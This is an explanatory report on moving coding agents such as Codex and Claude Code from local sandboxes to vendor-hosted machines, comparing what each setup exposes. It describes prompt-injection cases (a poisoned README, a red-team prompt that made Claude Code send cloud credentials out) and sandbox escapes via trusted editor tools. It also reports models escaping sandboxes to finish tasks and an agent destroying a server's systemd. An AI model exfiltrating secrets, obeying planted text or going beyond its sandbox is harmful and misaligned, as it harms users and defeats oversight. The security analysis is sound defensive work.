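# Running coding agents on vendor-hosted machines instead of hardening local sandboxes

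## Why coding agents are being moved off the developer's machine

A coding agent is software that takes a programming task in ordinary language and works through it with little further help. It reads and edits the project's files, runs commands such as the project's tests, checks the output and tries again. Two well-known examples, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, can work either on the programmer's own computer or on a machine the company supplies for the task. The companies promote these hosted machines partly on grounds of safety, because an agent that goes wrong there is not running on the programmer's laptop.

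An agent consists of a model, a harness and an execution environment. The model is the neural network that produces text, including the next command. The harness is the program around the model. It sends the model the task and some of the project's files, receives a command, has it run, returns the output to the model, and repeats this until the work is finished. The execution environment is the machine on which the commands run. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, treats the isolation of commands as one subsystem of the harness. That is a fair description of the software, but for security it is useful to treat the execution environment separately, because that is where the damage happens.

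The model is nearly always on a vendor's servers already. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, describes Codex on a laptop as managing a conversation between a person at a keyboard and a model in the cloud. So even in "local" use, any code the harness passes to the model leaves the laptop. Moving to a hosted machine changes the execution environment, which can be separated from both the model and the harness. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, released tools that leave Claude Code or Codex running on a Mac and send every command to a separate Linux system, which can itself be a virtual machine on the same Mac.

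The harness sometimes moves too. According to 龙 in *Codex主管Tibo*, Tibo Sottiaux, who heads Codex at OpenAI, said on a podcast that the hosted product ChatGPT Work runs the whole Codex harness in the cloud beside a virtual machine. Where the harness sits seems to matter less than where the commands run. Anthropic explains in *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering post, that Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, first ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's desktop. Any failure at startup made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the harness out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. It judged that this reduced security only minimally, because the virtual machine still limited the files and network available to everything the agent ran.

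### Where harmful commands come from

Harmful commands come from prompt injection or from model error. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. Suppose a developer asks an agent to install an open-source library, and the library's README file contains a paragraph telling agents to send the user's login keys to a web address. The model receives the developer's request and the README as the same kind of text, has no sure way to distinguish the user's instructions from the planted ones, and sometimes follows the planted ones. Anthropic also uses a poisoned README as an example, and points out that such a file can pass a malware check.

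Coding agents can do damage by mistake, without any attacker. An agent told to free some disk space might delete a folder it mistook for a cache. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a post on Codex's public issue tracker, the user lasertiger estimates the loss at more than $10,000, though this account is unconfirmed. Anthropic's admission that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task is better evidence. The company adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways nobody thought to forbid.

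Training lowers both risks but doesn't eliminate them. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, a single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the success rate rose to 5 or 6% when attackers had 100 adaptive attempts. An attacker who can plant text in many repositories can make repeated attempts.

A bad command can destroy whatever the agent has access to, which on an ordinary computer is nearly everything. Operating systems mostly attach permissions to users, so a program normally inherits all the access of the user who starts it. Wiesen says that Codex without a sandbox "can do everything the user can do". For a working developer, that usually includes server login keys, cloud credentials, every other project on the disk and perhaps the company's internal network. A text editor inherits the same access, but this worries few people because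 an editor does roughly what its programmers wrote it to do, while an agent runs commands that nobody wrote in advance. Developers took such risks before agents existed (Anthropic notes that they install packages from untrusted sources several times a week), but they typed the install commands themselves.

An agent that inherits a developer's access can leak the developer's credentials, as an exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026 showed. A researcher on its internal red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, persuaded an employee by email to give Claude Code a prepared prompt. The prompt looked like routine task instructions, but one step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model had no basis for treating it as an attack, and Anthropic concluded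 that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have prevented the theft.

### What a hardened local sandbox does

A local sandbox sets such limits on the developer's own computer. The operating system runs the agent's commands with reduced permissions, and any processes they start inherit those restrictions. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), OpenAI's November 2026 account, describes the sandbox as a set of file and network limits that the user controls. According to Bolin, OpenAI's first line of defence is training the model, but it also uses the sandbox because running commands on someone's computer is still risky.

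By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer but can write only inside the workspace, the folder in which the user started it. Even there, the folders that hold the version history and the agent's own settings stay read-only. Claude Code's sandbox likewise allows reading and confines writing to the workspace. A hijacked agent can therefore often read a login key, but the limit on network access stops it from sending the key away.

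That limit is strict by default. Codex gives commands no internet access unless the user turns it on, and the user can then restrict it to listed domains. Claude Code sends traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows only approved domains and asks the user about new ones. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025), which introduced the sandbox, argues that it needs both file and network limits. An agent with unrestricted network access could leak the files it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could tamper with files to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

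Approval prompts cover actions outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the Codex documentation as of June 2026, distinguishes the sandbox mode, which limits what a command can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask. With the usual settings, Codex edits files and runs tests in the workspace without asking, but asks before it writes elsewhere or uses the network. Before it had a sandbox, Claude Code asked permission for nearly every change and command. Anthropic's post of May 2026 reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. This is the company's own figure, and it shows that the sandbox made the agent less tiresome to use, not that it prevented harm.

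Building such a boundary is hard where the operating system offers little help. macOS has a suitable mechanism in Seatbelt, and Linux has bubblewrap and seccomp, but in Wiesen's judgment Windows had nothing that fitted. OpenAI's first Windows prototype avoided asking for administrator rights, so it could block network access only by changing settings that programs could ignore. Its replacement creates two special Windows users, runs the agent's commands as one of them, and has the firewall block all outgoing traffic from one of the two. It needs administrator rights at setup and several separate programs to run. Wiesen argues, probably rightly, that hardening a Windows laptop this way requires all of this complexity.

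Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Agenten-Sandbox* that by October 2026 GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Cursor all had a built-in local sandbox. An agent with a sandbox can still act outside it. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file-editing tools, MCP servers (connectors to outside tools and data) and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments) all run outside the sandbox.

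### Why developers loosen the limits

A sandbox on a developer's own computer protects only as long as the developer leaves it on. Ordinary programming often requires things the sandbox blocks, such as downloading a new package, and each one prompts the developer for approval. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of prompts. The company also found that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, which is usually called approval fatigue. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupted the agent more often.

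Users may then switch the limits off. Before Codex had its Windows sandbox, Windows users could either approve nearly every command, including reads, or choose Full Access, which removed both the approval prompts and the restrictions. Codex still has such a setting on every operating system. OpenAI labels it "not recommended", but tells people who run Codex in a container where the sandbox will not start to use it and rely on the container for isolation. Willison's impression is that many people give agents full access and hope for the best.

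Vendors have tried to reduce the strain of reviewing risky actions by having a second model do it for the user. Anthropic's version, auto mode, catches roughly 83% of actions that go beyond the agent's task before they run, so about one in six gets through. Willison thinks such checks work well but notes that, unlike a sandbox, they depend on a model judging each action correctly.

Hosted machines avoid the trade-off between safety and convenience. The developer can give the agent complete freedom because the machine holds little besides the project. Anthropic makes the general point that strict limits on what an agent can reach allow looser oversight. This is probably the best practical reason for moving, because a tired developer who clicks "approve" without checking has much less to lose on a hosted machine.

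### The move to hosted machines

OpenAI announced the hosted version of Codex on 16 May 2025, a few weeks after releasing Codex CLI, which runs in a terminal on the user's computer. Willison (2025) noted that day that the hosted machine could download a project's dependencies during setup, but that the agent then worked without a network connection. InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025) reported that Anthropic released Claude Code on the web, which runs each session in an isolated cloud environment, together with its local sandbox. Google's Jules and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent also run their tasks on hosted machines.

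At the end of September 2026, OpenAI rebuilt its hosted product around environments that users can keep and reuse. *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026), the forum announcement of 30 September, told users that they could close their laptops while their agents kept working, and could follow and steer a task from a phone. The announcement does not mention security, but people who adopt hosted agents for this convenience also get the change in security, whether or not they have thought about it. Vendors have not abandoned local agents, and Bolin's account of the local sandbox appeared seven weeks after the announcement.

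### The argument for moving

The case that a hosted machine can stand in for a well-defended laptop rests on six premises:

1. An agent can do harm only through what its commands reach.
2. A hosted machine cannot reach the developer's computer.
3. The hosted machine gets back less than the move took away.
4. The developer can keep the agent's access to the code repository narrow.
5. The vendor guards its machines and its stored authorisations at least as well as developers guard their laptops.
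6. The agent's work returns by a route that does not carry harm back.

Therefore moving execution can replace hardening the local sandbox.

The first two premises are nearly enough to show that moving the agent's commands off the developer's machine helps. The conclusion makes the stronger claim that moving them can replace hardening the local sandbox, so that a developer who does it can stop worrying about that sandbox. This requires the other four premises to hold as well.

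The claim that an agent can only harm what its commands can reach is close to true by definition, provided that "commands" includes everything the agent can set in motion. An agent with a connector to a company's email could do a good deal of damage without running a shell command, and moving the shell to another machine would not change that. Of the six claims, the one that a hosted machine cannot reach the laptop is closest to plain fact. OpenAI says Codex cloud's containers prevent access to the user's own system, and this should hold unless somebody builds a link back.

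It is harder to say whether a hosted machine regains less access than the move removed, because there is no common unit for comparing the two. A laptop holds all of a person's work. A hosted machine starts with one project and then gains whatever the project needs, such as internet access for packages, a password for the test database, or a connection to the company's private network. Anthropic says that in the containers where its chat product runs code, the possible damage is minimal, but so is the most the agent can do. Letting an agent do more generally means giving it back some access.

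The code is the one valuable thing that has to be available to the agent on the vendor's machine. To propose changes, the agent must be able to read the repository, and either the agent or another component must be able to write the changes to it. How narrow that permission can be depends on the code host and the vendor, and only partly on the developer.

A careless developer loses one laptop, whereas a vendor holds the machines and stored authorisations of a great many customers, so being "at least as good" at security as the average developer may not be enough. Anthropic says that on its hosted containers the task is to protect its own infrastructure and to protect its customers from one another. Using a vendor therefore requires trusting its security. Willison's arrangement runs the commands in a virtual machine on the developer's own computer, which keeps them away from the rest of the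 disk without requiring that trust.

The last premise is that somebody will eventually run the agent's code after the task is done. If the developer pulls the finished change onto a laptop and runs the tests there, any harmful code that got through review runs with the developer's full access, outside any sandbox the developer has stopped maintaining.

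## What remote execution is and how a hosted task runs

Remote execution means running an agent's commands on a machine other than the developer's computer. It does not matter where the model runs or where the developer reads the agent's messages. For example, if an agent mistakenly ran a command to delete every file it could find, and files vanished from the developer's computer, execution was local.

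A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and Willison's tools can send an agent's commands to one on the same Mac as the agent. It is better to count this as local execution, even though the virtual machine could loosely be called another machine, because the hardware and network connection are still the developer's, and anything that broke out of the virtual machine would reach the developer's own disk.

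A hosted machine is a virtual machine or container that a vendor supplies for one agent task. Running a task on one is a form of remote execution, but developers can also run tasks remotely without one.

### Cases that are easy to confuse

People most often mistake a setup for remote execution when the model runs in the cloud but its commands run locally, which is how most people use Codex or Claude Code in a terminal. This is local execution, because a command that deleted files would delete them from the user's laptop.

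Claude Code's Remote Control, which is easy to confuse with remote execution, connects a browser or phone to a session on the developer's own machine. A developer can type on a phone while the commands run on a desktop computer at home, with that computer's files and network. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, as it read in July 2026, recommends Remote Control for jobs too large for Anthropic's hosted machines, because the work then runs on the developer's own hardware. The command names are similar too. According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, `--cloud` starts a session on a hosted machine, and its older name, `--remote`, still works, while `--remote-control` runs every command on the user's own computer. A developer who mixes these up could believe that the agent is running on a hosted machine when it is still running on their laptop.

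OpenAI's product names are similarly confusing. Willison (2026) writes in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* that ChatGPT Work is "actually two products". The version on the website and in the phone apps runs in the cloud. The version in the desktop app, which used to be called Codex, reads files and runs programs on the user's computer. Desktop users can also send a coding task to the cloud by selecting that option when they start it. Users therefore have to check the task's setting, not just the product name, to know where commands run.

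Running an agent on a rented server counts as remote execution. The developer logs in over SSH, the standard encrypted way to operate another computer from a terminal, and starts the agent there. MacStories reported on an early version of a Codex app feature that connects to remote development machines this way. This report doesn't call such a server a hosted machine, because no agent vendor supplies it for a single task. The server may run for months and accumulate several projects and a few login keys, as a laptop does. The agent no longer runs on the developer's laptop, but the developer still has to keep tasks separate from each other.

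An agent running in a container on the user's laptop still runs locally. A container is a group of programs that have their own view of files and the network but share the operating system's core, the kernel, with everything else on the machine. OpenAI publishes an example container for Codex that includes a firewall, and says this kind of setup gives substantial protection. It also warns that if the user turns off Codex's own sandbox inside the container, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including the Codex login credentials.

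Remote execution therefore guarantees only that the developer's computer is not the machine that gets damaged. The definition does not rank setups by safety, and a laptop container that holds one project may well put less at risk than a rented server full of keys.

A task can also move between machines partway through. Claude Code's teleport command copies a cloud session's conversation into the developer's terminal, where the work continues on the laptop. Commands then run locally, though the agent may be acting on plans it made and text it read on the hosted machine. It therefore makes most sense to identify where execution happens for each part of a task.

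### One task from request to shutdown

Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix a failing test in an invoicing program. Claude Code's cloud sessions are a good example because Anthropic documents most of the steps.

The developer writes the request in a browser, in the desktop or phone app, or in the terminal. The December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* also lists scheduled tasks and Claude Tag, which lets members of an organisation call on Claude from Slack, as ways to start a session. Cloud sessions are open to subscribers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans and to some Enterprise users, and a company can restrict them to certain roles. Anthropic still called the feature a research preview in July 2026, but its November description does not use that label.

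Anthropic then creates a virtual machine for the session. In July 2026 this was a fresh Ubuntu Linux system with roughly 4 virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk, regardless of the developer's own operating system. It comes with common programming languages and databases installed. While the machine starts, Claude Code holds any further messages from the developer.

Next, the machine clones the repository, copying the project and its history from GitHub. If the developer starts the task from the terminal, the machine copies GitHub's version of their current branch, which leaves out changes that exist only on the laptop. If GitHub doesn't have that branch, the session starts from an earlier commit (a saved version of the project) or from the repository's default branch, and the terminal prints a notice.

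There is an exception when a project has no link to an online host, or when Anthropic's GitHub app is not installed on the repository. The `--cloud` command then packs up the local repository and uploads it, normally including the history of all branches and any uncommitted changes to files that Git (the version-control program) already tracks. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code holds back uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest credentials. When running natively on Windows, it uploads those changes too. This should rarely matter in a well-kept project, where Git ignores most secret files, but it can in a careless one.

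Next, if the developer has written a setup script, it runs with full administrator rights on the new machine before Claude Code starts. The script typically installs whatever the project needs, and if it fails, the session does not start. Claude Code then launches and runs any startup commands defined in the repository. People chose all of these commands in advance, but the packages the commands download can contain code that nobody on the team has read.

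In the agent phase, the model takes over choosing commands and works on the failing test. The developer can send corrections but cannot type commands on the machine directly, and must ask Claude to run them. A cloud session runs both shell commands and file edits on the same virtual machine, whereas the local sandbox does not cover the file-editing tools. This makes the cloud session's boundary simpler to describe and probably simpler to get right.

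Claude delivers its changes by pushing them to a branch on GitHub. The developer reads them in the browser, comments on any lines that look wrong, and can open a pull request, a formal proposal to merge the changes into the project. The developer can also pull the session into a terminal and finish the work by hand.

A hosted task can continue after it delivers its work, for as long as the pull request stays open. With the auto-fix feature, Claude watches the pull request and responds when an automatic check fails or a reviewer comments. It pushes a correction if the fix seems clear and otherwise asks the developer. It may also reply to reviewers under the developer's GitHub name, with a label showing that the reply came from Claude Code.

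Anthropic reclaims the machine after the session has been idle for a while, and reopening the session starts a new machine. A session waiting for the developer to approve the use of an outside connector also counts as idle and can expire.

### Codex cloud before and after September 2026

OpenAI has run Codex cloud on two designs. According to documentation from June 2026 and OpenAI's export of its documentation from March, each task ran in an isolated container that OpenAI managed. *Codex Cloud Environment Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the sequence as of May. Codex created a container, checked out the repository and looked for a cached copy of an earlier container. If there was none, it ran the setup script. The model then started work on the task.

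By default, OpenAI removed stored secrets and cut the network connection before the model began to act. This is the clearest case of a vendor using the task's life cycle as a safeguard. Instructions planted in the repository could influence the model only after the secrets and network access were gone, though a malicious package could still act during setup.

It is hard to tell from the word "container" how strong the isolation was. Programs in a container share a kernel with their host, so a serious kernel flaw can let them escape, while a virtual machine has its own kernel. But in June 2026 OpenAI was offering business customers "larger virtual machines" for cloud tasks under the same product. The most likely explanation is that the containers ran inside virtual machines, a common arrangement, although OpenAI may just have used the two terms loosely.

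On 11 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Ona, formerly Gitpod, a 79-person company that ran cloud development environments. In *OpenAI Acquires Ona*, Vaughan (2026) interpreted the deal as a move from sandboxes that lasted for one session to environments that persist. That change came on 30 September with reusable environments, confirming Vaughan's interpretation.

The new design adds a setup stage before any task exists, according to CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), a guide of 7 October that summarises OpenAI's documentation. The user picks the GitHub repositories the environment needs. Codex inspects them, identifies the languages, packages and services the project uses, installs these and tests the result. The user then reads a report, checks the files and publishes the environment. Each new task starts in its own isolated workspace with a copy of the published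 files.

Under the older design, a script prepared the machine before the model started. Now the model helps prepare the machine by reading the repository, so instructions planted there could influence what goes into the environment from which every later task starts. The user's review before publishing is the check against this, and how well it works must depend on how closely people read a report about installed packages. CodeReport Global does not mention any such attack, and the danger is an inference from the order of the steps.

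A Codex cloud task is a session not tied to any particular device, according to Tailscale, which sells software for private networks. New tasks run on virtual machines, which OpenAI's setup instructions, as quoted by Tailscale, call "new cloud task VMs". OpenAI had built in support for Tailscale's software by the week of the launch, when it was still rolling out cloud tasks to paid ChatGPT accounts.

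A user starts a task on the web or in the desktop app. Tasks at first required a GitHub repository, but by 25 November accounts with a default cloud environment could start a project from scratch without connecting GitHub, according to *ChatGPT網頁版整合新版Codex！不用GitHub也能直接開發程式* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. When the task ends, the user reviews the changed files and test results, then commits the changes or opens a pull request.

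### Jules and Copilot cloud agent

Google's Jules has kept its name and appears to be out of beta. *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* (Korevec, 2025) announced a public beta on 20 May 2025, some months after Google first showed the agent. *Jules is out of beta!* (Google, 2025) announced the end of the beta on 6 August 2025 and introduced paid plans with higher limits. Google's *FAQ* for Jules still described it as being in public beta in July 2026, but the FAQ is probably outdated, so the dated announcement should carry more weight. The FAQ also shows that Jules was still available that summer, with both free and paid plans.

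To start a Jules task, a user connects GitHub and writes a request. Google creates a fresh virtual machine in its own cloud, where Jules clones the repository, installs the dependencies and makes the changes. The user can supply a setup script, but not one that leaves a program running, such as a development server. Jules notifies the user when its plan is ready and again when the task is complete. If a task fails, Jules retries it before reporting the failure. Jules returns its changes to GitHub as commits on a branch, from which the user can open a pull request.

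Google tells users to take the same precautions on the machine that they would take on "any public or shared compute surface" and holds them responsible for the code they run. The fresh machine protects the next task from the current one, but it does little to protect whatever the user has brought into the current task.

GitHub's agent was called Copilot coding agent until spring 2026, when it became Copilot cloud agent. The old name was easy to confuse with Copilot's agent features in code editors, which run commands on the developer's computer. The new name at least indicates where the work happens. GitHub's agent is the only one of the four built on a service that programmers already used for something else. That service is GitHub Actions, an automation system best known for running a project's tests after each change. It runs each job on a machine called a runner, and GitHub's standard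 runner is a virtual machine created for one job and then discarded.

A user with write access to the repository assigns Copilot an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests) or asks for a change in a chat window. GitHub starts a runner, which clones the repository and runs any setup steps the project has defined in a file. The agent works on the runner and delivers a branch, usually with a draft pull request. Because the setup file is in the repository, a team can review changes to it like any other code. Claude Code's setup script is stored in the environment's settings, outside the repository, so the usual code review doesn't cover it.

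GitHub Actions also lets a project choose other runners, including ones on the customer's own hardware, and Anthropic offers a similar option with self-hosted environments. A task on the customer's hardware still runs remotely from the developer's laptop, but not on the vendor's machine.

### What a snapshot keeps

Installing a large project's dependencies can take many minutes, so vendors save the result to spare users that wait on every task. They do this with a snapshot, a copy of a machine's disk at one moment, which they can use as the starting disk for later machines. In *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone*, Google lists the reuse of previous setups among the improvements made during the beta and gives speed as the reason. A new Jules machine can therefore start with an earlier setup already on it.

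According to Anthropic, its service takes a snapshot of the files after the setup script finishes, and later sessions in the same environment start from that snapshot and skip the script. The snapshot keeps installed packages, downloaded container images and any other files the script wrote, but not running programs. If the script started a database, for example, the database's files will still be on disk in the next session, but Claude has to start the database again.

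Anthropic takes the snapshot before Claude Code launches, so it doesn't include anything the agent does later. If the agent installs a package mid-session, for example, the package does not reach other sessions. A hijacked agent should therefore not be able to tamper with the next session's starting disk merely by changing files on its own machine.

Anthropic keeps a snapshot for roughly seven days, unless someone changes the setup script or the list of allowed network addresses first. If the script installs a package on Monday that turns out to be malicious, and the publisher withdraws it on Tuesday, a session started on Friday could still begin with the bad copy on its disk. On a laptop, a developer with the same problem would have to remove the package by hand. Here, editing the setup script forces a rebuild, which is easier, but the developer has to know that a rebuild is needed.

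According to *Codex Cloud Environments* (Vaughan, 2026), the older Codex cloud kept a prepared container for up to 12 hours, after which the next task repeated the full setup. The reusable environments last longer. Each new task starts from the published files, and publishing a newer version affects only tasks that begin afterwards. Codex can also refresh the repository in the background while keeping the stored dependencies. The agent then has current code but packages that may be weeks old, which is convenient but not equivalent to a clean installation.

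### Why "ephemeral" is only partly true

Parts of a hosted task outlast the machine that runs it. People often call hosted machines ephemeral, meaning that they exist briefly and leave nothing behind. That fairly describes a standard GitHub runner or a Jules virtual machine, but it is misleading when applied to a whole task.

When Anthropic reclaims an idle machine and the developer reopens the Claude Code session, it resumes on a new machine with the old conversation restored. Any shell commands and helper agents that were still running are lost, and Claude Code tells the model which ones stopped. The new disk removes malicious files, but the restored conversation includes whatever the model had read. If the model had read a README with malicious instructions planted in it, those instructions could still be in the conversation, unless Claude Code had dropped them when summarising earlier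 messages.

Because the conversation is stored, "ephemeral" also doesn't accurately describe what a vendor holds. Sessions stay in the user's list until the user deletes them, which permanently removes their data. Archiving a session only takes it out of the main list. Organisations that have Anthropic's Zero Data Retention setting switched on cannot use cloud sessions, presumably because the feature depends on keeping the session.

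Since September 2026, Codex has gone further by also keeping a task's files. When a user returns to a task, the workspace still has its uncommitted changes and the tools the agent installed. This helps with work that lasts several days, but anything harmful that got into the workspace will still be there too. Other tasks have their own copies, so they aren't affected unless someone has published the damage as part of an environment. OpenAI still advises users to commit important work, because saved task files don't replace version control.

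The word "ephemeral" can apply to only part of a hosted task. Tailscale's guide has users register Codex machines on their private network as "ephemeral" devices, so each one is removed from the network after it goes offline, but the task's files remain in OpenAI's storage.

ChatGPT Work in the cloud is at the far end of the range, since Willison found that its sessions share one persistent file system. It is mainly for office tasks and is not one of the four coding agents here, but coding agents can also end up sharing storage. In its September 2026 instructions for environments that customers run themselves, OpenAI warns that agents sharing an environment can use the same files and credentials, and tells customers to separate environments by user or workload. With shared storage, whatever one session leaves behind can affect the next, as on an ordinary laptop.

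The branch outlasts everything else, because deleting the machine doesn't affect work the agent has already pushed to GitHub. Claude Code runs startup commands it finds in the repository, so if a harmful change to those commands reached the main branch, it would run on every new machine. The four products compare as follows, based on the latest description available for each.

| Product | Machine type | Lifetime | What a task starts from | Form of delivery |
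|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud (October–November 2026) | Virtual machine; before 30 September 2026, an OpenAI-managed container | One workspace per task, whose files OpenAI saves for later | The files of a published, reusable environment | Changed files to review, then a commit or pull request |
| Jules (July 2026) | Virtual machine in Google's cloud | One task | A clone from GitHub, sometimes on top of an earlier setup | Commits on a GitHub branch, which can become a pull request |
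| Copilot cloud agent (2026) | GitHub Actions runner, normally a virtual machine | One job | A clone from GitHub, followed by the project's setup steps | A branch, usually with a draft pull request |
| Claude Code cloud sessions (July–December 2026) | Anthropic-managed virtual machine running Ubuntu | Until the session goes idle; reopening it brings a new machine with the old conversation | A clone from GitHub or an uploaded copy, on a snapshot up to about seven days old | A pushed branch, a pull request, or the session continued in the developer's terminal |

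## What the agent can no longer reach

How much protection a hosted machine adds depends on what was on the laptop and how much of that a local sandbox would have protected anyway.

### What a laptop exposes

The most obvious exposure is files outside the project. A command running with the developer's access can read or delete other clients' code, personal documents and anything on a connected backup drive.

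Attackers usually want credentials more than documents, and they know the standard places where tools store them. SSH key files let the holder log in to a server without a password. Cloud providers' command-line tools keep a login on disk, and package registries issue tokens that let the holder publish new versions of a package. Browsers store sessions that keep a user signed in to email or an admin page. Many developers also put API keys in shell variables, which every program launched from the terminal inherits. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, the cloud credentials that Claude Code leaked came from the employee's own login, which would not have been on a hosted machine with nothing added.

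Local services are programs on the laptop that take requests from other programs there. A test database usually listens on localhost, the name a computer uses for itself, and often has a weak password because nobody outside can connect. Docker, the most common program for running containers, takes requests through a socket, a connection point that looks like a file. Docker can give a container access to the laptop's folders, so a command that can use the socket can generally reach most of the developer's files. The SSH agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, keeps unlocked keys in memory and uses them on request, so a command can log in to a server without reading a key file.

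The laptop may also be on the office network, directly or through a VPN (an encrypted connection that lets a remote computer join the network). Internal systems often trust any machine on that network.

The easiest exposure to overlook comes from other programs that act on files the agent writes. Code editors, Git tools and test runners read settings from the project folder and may run commands those settings name. An agent that can write only inside the project can therefore cause code to run outside its sandbox.

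### One laptop in three setups

Suppose Ruth maintains an invoicing program on a Mac that also holds two other clients' projects. She has an SSH key, a login for Amazon's cloud (AWS), a token for npm (the main registry of JavaScript packages) and a GitHub token in a shell variable. Her test database contains a copy of real customers' invoices. Docker, the SSH agent and the office VPN are running, and the invoicing project is open in her editor.

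The table compares what an agent's shell commands could do to each of these. The middle column covers Claude Code's sandbox on a Mac, turned on with all other settings at the defaults Anthropic documented between October and December 2026. The last column covers a Claude Code cloud session to which Ruth has added no variables, secrets or connectors.

| On Ruth's laptop | No sandbox | Local sandbox on, other settings at defaults | Hosted machine, nothing added |
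|---|---|---|---|
| Other clients' projects, personal documents | Read, change, delete | Read only | Not there |
| SSH key, AWS login, npm token | Read and use | Read, but use or send only through hosts Ruth approves | Not there |
| Browser sessions | Read the files, though the browser may encrypt them | Same reading, no changes | Not there |
| GitHub token in a shell variable | Read and use | Read, but use or send only through hosts Ruth approves | Not there |
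| Customer data in the localhost database | Read and change | No connection by default | Not there |
| Docker socket and SSH agent | Use freely | No connection by default | Not there |
| Office network over the VPN | Connect | Connect only to hosts Ruth approves | Not there |
| Editor and Git tools that act on project files | Can set them off | Cannot write several of the trigger files, can write others | Ruth's tools are not there, but files can come back with the branch |
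| Invoicing code and its history | Read and change | Read and change | Read and change |

Many people who think they have a local sandbox (the middle column) are running without one (the column to its left). Anthropic ships Claude Code with the sandbox off, so Ruth has to turn it on. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox instead of stopping, and it has no sandbox on native Windows. Without a sandbox, Ruth depends on permission prompts, and Anthropic notes that a shell command she approves can write anywhere her account can. The University of Vermont's guide for staff and students, *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything.

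The largest gap in the middle column is that a sandboxed command can read Ruth's SSH key and AWS login. It also inherits her shell variables, including secrets. The network limit should stop it from sending these away, but its output goes to the model, so any key it prints reaches the vendor's servers. A command can also copy a key into a project file, which Ruth may later push to GitHub without noticing.

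The network limit depends on someone answering permission prompts sensibly. According to Anthropic's documentation, if Ruth switches to the mode that bypasses these prompts, commands can reach hosts outside her list unless she or her company has locked it. In that mode, Claude can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox without asking. A developer who turns off the prompts because the sandbox is on therefore loses much of the sandbox's protection.

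Docker is a similar case. On a Mac, the sandbox blocks commands from reaching local sockets, but on Linux Ruth would have to install an optional filter to do that. Many projects need Docker for their tests, and Claude Code lets users exempt commands from the sandbox. Anthropic warns that a broad exemption for Docker covers everything Docker can do, which brings back most of what is in the left-hand column.

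Ruth could close the reading gap by changing more settings. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, but she can list files and variables that sandboxed commands may not see. She can also mask a credential, so that the command gets a placeholder and a proxy on her machine puts in the real value only on requests to hosts she has chosen. Like the rest of the sandbox, these rules don't cover Claude's own file tools. Codex has a comparable feature, which was still in beta in July 2026. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that can deny all access to the SSH folder, or limit reading to the project and the system files that common tools need.

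With such settings, a local sandbox can protect credentials almost as well as the hosted machine. But Ruth has to think of every item, and any she forgets stays exposed locally, whereas it was never on the hosted machine. The gap is wide at the default settings, as PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) also concludes. PromptArmor, a security firm that advises companies on these settings, found that the Codex desktop app can read any file on the computer even in its most restrictive ordinary mode, while Codex cloud can read only the code it receives at the start.

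### Does the hosted machine really have no way back?

The claim that a hosted machine cannot reach the developer's computer holds up well. Anthropic says that anything Ruth has installed or configured only on her own machine is not available in a Claude Code cloud session. A session started from Slack can't read the user's machine either, according to Anthropic's guide to using Claude there. Kiro, another coding agent with cloud sessions, also leaves the user's personal settings folder on the laptop. These are vendors' descriptions, but they follow from how the machines work. The hosted machine is a separate computer in a data centre, and an ordinary laptop behind a home or office router does not accept connections from outside, so someone would have to set up a link between them, such as a private-network connection.

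Leaving everything behind slightly reduces safety, because any personal rules Ruth has written to forbid Claude Code from touching certain files or running certain commands also stay on the laptop. Rules she commits to the repository are carried over, and the session receives a company's central policy separately.

Connectors to outside services keep working after the move. Ruth's email connector belongs to her account, and its traffic goes through Anthropic's servers, so she can also enable it in a cloud session. PromptArmor counts each Codex plugin as an added risk, both locally and in the cloud. In April 2026 it told OpenAI about a flaw that let a prompt injection extract whole emails from Codex in its default mode, with no action by the user.

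### Sandboxes undone by trusted programs

The last exposure on the list, programs that act on files the agent writes, was the weak point of several local sandboxes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways the firm Pillar Security found to get past the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Pillar sells a product that watches for this problem, but the vendors confirmed and fixed most of the findings.

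In four of the seven, the agent wrote a file that it was entitled to write, and a program outside the sandbox later acted on it:

- Cursor's Python extension looks for the copy of Python that a project uses, and runs it to identify it. The agent could alter that copy.
- Cursor's Git integration trusted version-history settings that sat under an unexpected folder name.
- Cursor ran hooks from a settings file in the project.
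- Antigravity's editor ran a task that the agent had written into the project's editor settings.

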